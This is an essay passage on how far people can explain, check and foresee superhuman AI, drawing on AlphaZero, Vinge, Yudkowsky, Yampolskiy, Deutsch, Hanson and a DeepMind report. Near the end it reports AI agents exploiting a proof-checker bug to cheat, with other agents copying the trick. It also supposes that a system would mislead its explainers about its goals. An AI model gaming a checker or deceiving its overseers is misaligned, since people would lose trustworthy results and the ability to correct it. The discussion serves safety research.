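Researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the line of play it chose from a slightly worse one. They discarded most of these patterns, keeping only those that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions and that were not already common in human games.

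Four leading grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four picked AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved more than others.

The study included only four grandmasters and deliberately chose ideas that looked teachable, so it shows that human players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not how many are beyond them. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without anyone putting the ideas into words, so they may have become better at using an idea without being able to explain it.

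Chess is unusually well suited to learning from AI. AlphaZero stayed the same while the researchers studied it, the grandmasters had spent their lives on the game, and a strong program can quickly judge any move. Blanc and colleagues had similar advantages with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. An engineer trying to learn from an AI system that the company replaces every few months has far fewer of these advantages.

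### Which abilities people still have

By the end of 2026, people had lost different abilities in different places.

| | Explaining | Checking | Foreseeing | Keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Within weeks for some proofs, probably years for others | Very strong for formal proofs | Poor for particular problems | Lost |
| Reasoning records | Partial, and only while the text reflects the real work | Weak by reading alone | Useful when a model states a bad plan, much less so otherwise | Only with AI doing most of the reading |
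| Tests of ability | Little, because a score doesn't show how a system works | Good where a program can grade the work, poor for judgement | Rough for the trend, poor for particular abilities | Slipping |

In mathematics, people can be nearly certain that a result is right even after they can no longer keep pace with the AI and have lost much of their ability to explain its work. This is the most reassuring of the three findings, but it depends on having a precise statement for the AI to prove. Number theorists had such a statement for the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed. No one has stated precisely what it means for a model to behave well when nobody is watching, so developers have to rely on reasoning records and tests for that question, which is the one that matters most in a takeoff.

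## Vinge's claim that the future past superhuman AI cannot be foreseen

By late 2026, people could not say which famous problem AI would solve next, but they could still forecast the general trend. Vernor Vinge thought they would eventually be unable to forecast even that. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that people would create minds greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

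### Animals, people and what comes next

Vinge argues mainly by analogy. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to be tried out in the world. People can imagine the results of a change without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected greater minds to run such mental tests much faster still, and to differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. History would then depend on decisions that people could not predict. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to meet this "opaque wall". They used to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future.

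Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from ours. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He based his claim that the future past superhuman AI cannot be foreseen mostly on strong superhumanity.

The analogy allows humans some foresight about superhuman AI. A dog will never understand a mortgage, but it may know that a suitcase in the hall means somebody is leaving.

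In 1998, Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from other writers, several of whom attacked the word "unknowable". Vinge replied with a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, found it hard to object to that. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while the unconscious part supplied extraordinarily good intuition.

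### Soft and hard takeoffs

In *Singularity*, another post to the list the same month, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities as if he were betting. He put a very hard takeoff first. He put no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage complex enough systems. Gentler routes, such as technology that makes people more intelligent, ranked lower.

Vinge also said he would bet on stagnation if programmers went on designing software step by step, but that the singularity was probably coming if the most powerful computers began to use unpredictable methods resembling biology. Neural networks fit that second description well, so he foresaw quite a lot about the period before superhuman AI.

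In a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) contrasted two ways the transition to superhuman AI might happen. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about this kind. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, like an avalanche or an earthquake, and he thought it might well be beyond any rational planning. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he wanted more work on tools that amplify human intelligence. These might not slow the transition, but they could help researchers keep up with it.

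By 2026, obvious precursors to superhuman AI had been appearing for years. A takeoff from here could still be as short as the hard takeoff Vinge described, but these precursors would have given some warning.

### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a more exact account of what people can foresee about a mind more capable than their own. Yudkowsky imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for either player, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

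Suppose a spectator guesses three of Kasparov's moves in ten. The chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 0.3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. But if Kasparov's rating is *d* points above his opponent's, the standard rating formula gives his expected score as

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 800 points above their opponent has an expected score of 99%, so a spectator can be nearly certain of the result while being almost as certain to predict the moves incorrectly.

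The forecast relies on knowing what Kasparov wants. Suppose the spectator thinks there is a 90% chance that he is trying to win and a 10% chance that he is trying to lose, in which case he certainly will. The expected score falls to 0.9 × 99%, or 89%. Doubling the rating lead raises it only to 90%, and no amount of skill can raise it further, because the spectator is only 90% sure of Kasparov's goal.

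Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the goals *AI 2027* assigns to it. A forecast that depends on those goals can't be more likely than that to come true, even if the AI is certain to achieve them.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another answered that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball would end up. With Kasparov, knowing the odds of each move isn't enough, and one also has to know that he is trying to win. A third reader saw nothing remarkable in this, because a thermostat set to 20°C also lets us predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it means that predicting outcomes from goals would work even for minds quite unlike ours. But people set a thermostat's target directly, whereas developers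 train an AI system and then have to infer what it is aiming at.

Chess also limits the possible moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game, but knows it won't knock over the pieces. Outside chess, the range of possible actions is much less clear, and how a result is reached matters too. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, and he can predict that they will arrive without predicting the turns. He would also want to know that his friend won't drive on the pavement to save time.

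### What Yampolskiy's proof assumes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to prove in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that superhuman AI is unpredictable. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

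This proof shows only that a person cannot predict every decision correctly, so it would hold even if just one prediction in a million were wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance and may foresee the overall result. The proof also assumes that the person works without help. A poor chess player can predict a program's moves by running an identical copy on a second computer, without becoming a grandmaster. Developers can also run an AI system in a simulation before they give it a real task. This works only if the system behaves the same way in both, and it cannot show what a system will do before that system exists.

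Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will produce a particular output. Developers don't need such a method, because they can restrict themselves to programs they can prove things about, as the writers of proof checkers do. Nobody yet knows how to do this for the important behaviour of a large neural network, but Rice's theorem isn't the reason.

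Another argument comes from Stephen Wolfram, who holds that the only way to find out what some complex processes will do is to run them. Yampolskiy himself quotes a reply from the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that such processes can still be predictable in outline, even when the details are not.

Yampolskiy's companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, argues that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. A full account of billions of calculations is too long for anyone to take in, so a shorter one has to leave something out. An incomplete explanation can still be useful, as when a mechanic says why a car won't start without describing every part. But the listener needs to know that the missing details would not change her decision, and she usually has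 to take somebody's word for that.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can make it safer. The first claim is probably true, but it is also true of other technologies, such as bridges. His arguments don't show how much about AI is unpredictable or whether the unpredictable part includes anything important.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds passed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations, and that there is no higher one. Dogs never passed it, so we can't infer the limits of a faster human mind from those of a faster dog mind. AI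 may think more quickly and remember more, but people can also gain speed and memory by using computers.

If Deutsch is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity doesn't exist. Mathematicians have proved the claim about computers, but the claim about minds is only an argument, and people who think intelligence has further thresholds won't accept it.

Even if it is true, the condition about time matters a great deal in a takeoff. At the million-fold speed that Yudkowsky imagined, an AI system would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. To follow that work within a day, a person would need an explanation a million times shorter than the thinking behind it. Some discoveries can be compressed this much, since a student can learn in an afternoon a law of physics that took centuries to find. It is much less clear that a plan for running an economy could be.

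Deutsch also doubts that people can foresee the future, with or without AI. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could describe it would already have made it. Yampolskiy's proof has much the same form, but Deutsch's argument doesn't require a superhuman mind. People in 1900 could not foresee the internet, though the people who built it were no cleverer. On this view, people have never been able to foresee events beyond the point where undiscovered knowledge begins to matter. AI would bring that point closer by making discoveries arrive sooner.

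### A forecast from beyond the wall

Hanson has tried to describe in detail the kind of future that Vinge claimed cannot be foreseen. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that people learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, an "em", on a computer. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. Since anyone can copy an em, employers never run short of good workers, and competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every month or so. Hanson bases most of this on ordinary economics and what engineers and social scientists already know.

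Hanson can use this method because ems have human minds, so he knows roughly what they want. For the same reason, the book is weak evidence about AI that isn't copied from a human mind.

Hanson expects the age of ems to last one or two calendar years, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Foraging and farming each gave way to a faster-growing economy after a limited number of doublings. At one doubling a month, the em economy would double 12 to 24 times in one or two years, growing between 4,000-fold and 17-million-fold. Hanson expects another era to follow but doesn't claim to know what it would be like. Ems might also have redesigned their own minds by then, in which case his assumptions about human nature would no longer hold.

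Competition could make other kinds of AI partly predictable too. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to follow some ordinary economic logic. Whatever they wanted, they would need energy and computers, and the wasteful ones would fall behind. This argument requires several rivals of similar ability. Bostrom also thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence from the values its creators would give it, but that works only if developers succeed in giving it the values they intend.

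### How far AI could surpass the experts

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thinks the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. Small errors in a forecast grow, and past a certain point more thinking doesn't help. If an error doubles every two days, making the measurements a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only about twenty days.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) draws on research into expertise to ask how close human experts already are to such limits. People become experts by learning which features of a situation matter, which takes practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters get such feedback and become very good. Long experience helps stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts much less, because they mostly lack it.

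Some things may be impossible to predict, however good the feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

Still, people vary a great deal in how well they predict political events over shorter periods. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters did better than professional analysts who had access to secret information. The organisers used the Brier score, on which lower is better. A forecaster who gives probability *q* to what happens scores 2(1 − *q*)², so always saying 50% scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, the same as someone who gave 57% to the right answer every time. By the end of the second year, the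 superforecasters had reached 0.07, the same as someone who gave it 81% every time. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that people are probably not close to them and AI could do considerably better. He also thinks it remains plausible that AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The evidence supports the claim about prediction much better than the claim about speed, because the gap between good and average forecasters shows that improvement is possible but not how quickly a machine could achieve it.

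The same research is discouraging for takeoff forecasters. Takeoff has never happened before, and the clearest feedback on their forecasts will come too late to use, which puts them in much the same position as the intelligence analysts.

### From AGI to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind try to map what could follow AGI. They count a system as superintelligent only if, on virtually any task, it outdoes tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years with the technology of 2010, and takes a tenth of the time or less.

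Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, which AI could follow all at once. Developers could keep adding computing power and data, or find a fundamentally new method. Many AGI systems could work together as a company or a market and be superintelligent only as a group. Or AI could improve itself. Only the first route has past trends to extrapolate. Each year, better chips multiply effective computing by about 1.5, more investment by about 2.5 and better algorithms by about 3. Together they multiply it by about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If that growth continued for ten years, companies could run more copies of each of today's systems than there are people on Earth.

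The report lists seven things that could slow all this down, and something that might counter each of them:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs short | Simulations and data made by AI |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
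| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Very large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Learning directly from the physical world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly enough | AI that creates the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

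Whether people could follow superhuman AI depends most on the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but limited that text to knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If this barrier holds, even very capable AI will keep thinking in concepts that people invented, and people will have some hope of following it. If AI gets past the barrier, the new concepts that make it superintelligent will also make it harder to understand.

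The theoretical upper limit of intelligence can be described mathematically, as an agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent does better on average across all these environments, weighted this way. But no computer can run AIXI, and we can infer little from it about what a real machine below that limit could do.

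Physical limits have a similar weakness as a guide. They rule some things out and occasionally suggest something specific. For example, light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which a mind running a million times as fast as ours would experience as more than 18 hours, so such a mind would probably do most of its thinking in one place. But Genewein and colleagues say nobody can use these limits to tell whether superintelligence could cure ageing. Computers can beat everyone at chess with a good approximation, even if perfect play provably needs an impossibly long search. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it.

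The report predicts a series of transformations as AI improves, rather than a single one when AGI arrives. If so, people would face several smaller limits on what they can foresee, and could revise their forecasts after passing each one.

### Whether a slow takeoff moves the wall

If Deutsch's argument is right, how far ahead people can see depends on how much discovery happens in between. Suppose a good forecaster can see the outline of the next twenty years of ordinary progress. If AI produces ten years of progress per calendar year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the same forecaster can see two years ahead, and at a hundred years of progress per year, about ten weeks. A slower takeoff therefore moves the limit of foresight further away in calendar time and gives people more time to act on what they can see.

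A slow takeoff might also give people time to learn from each generation of AI about the next. They would study the first system until they trusted it, then have it explain the second, and so on. Suppose they need three months to absorb each explanation. If a new generation arrives every year, they can keep this up indefinitely. If the first gap is a year and each later gap is half as long as the last, they fall behind in the fourth gap, which lasts only a month and a half.

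Extra time doesn't stop mistakes from building up along the chain. If each explanation preserves 95% of what matters, about 60% is left after ten generations. At 99%, about 90% is left. Independent checks could stop the losses from accumulating. Proof checkers provide them in mathematics, and strong chess programs provided them for the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero. Most other work would need a different test, such as having people use the explanation to predict what the new system will do in situations they haven't seen. If their predictions don't improve, they haven't learned much from the explanation, however convincing it sounds.

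The explainers would also have to be honest. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. This gives some reason to hope that AI systems would report on one another, provided that people pay attention to the reports and the honest systems can resist persuasion by the others.

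The newest system's goal would be the most useful information for such a chain to pass on, since the chess example shows how much people can foresee from a goal alone. It is also the information the chain is most likely to get wrong, because a system with a goal its developers would reject has a good reason to mislead the explainer.
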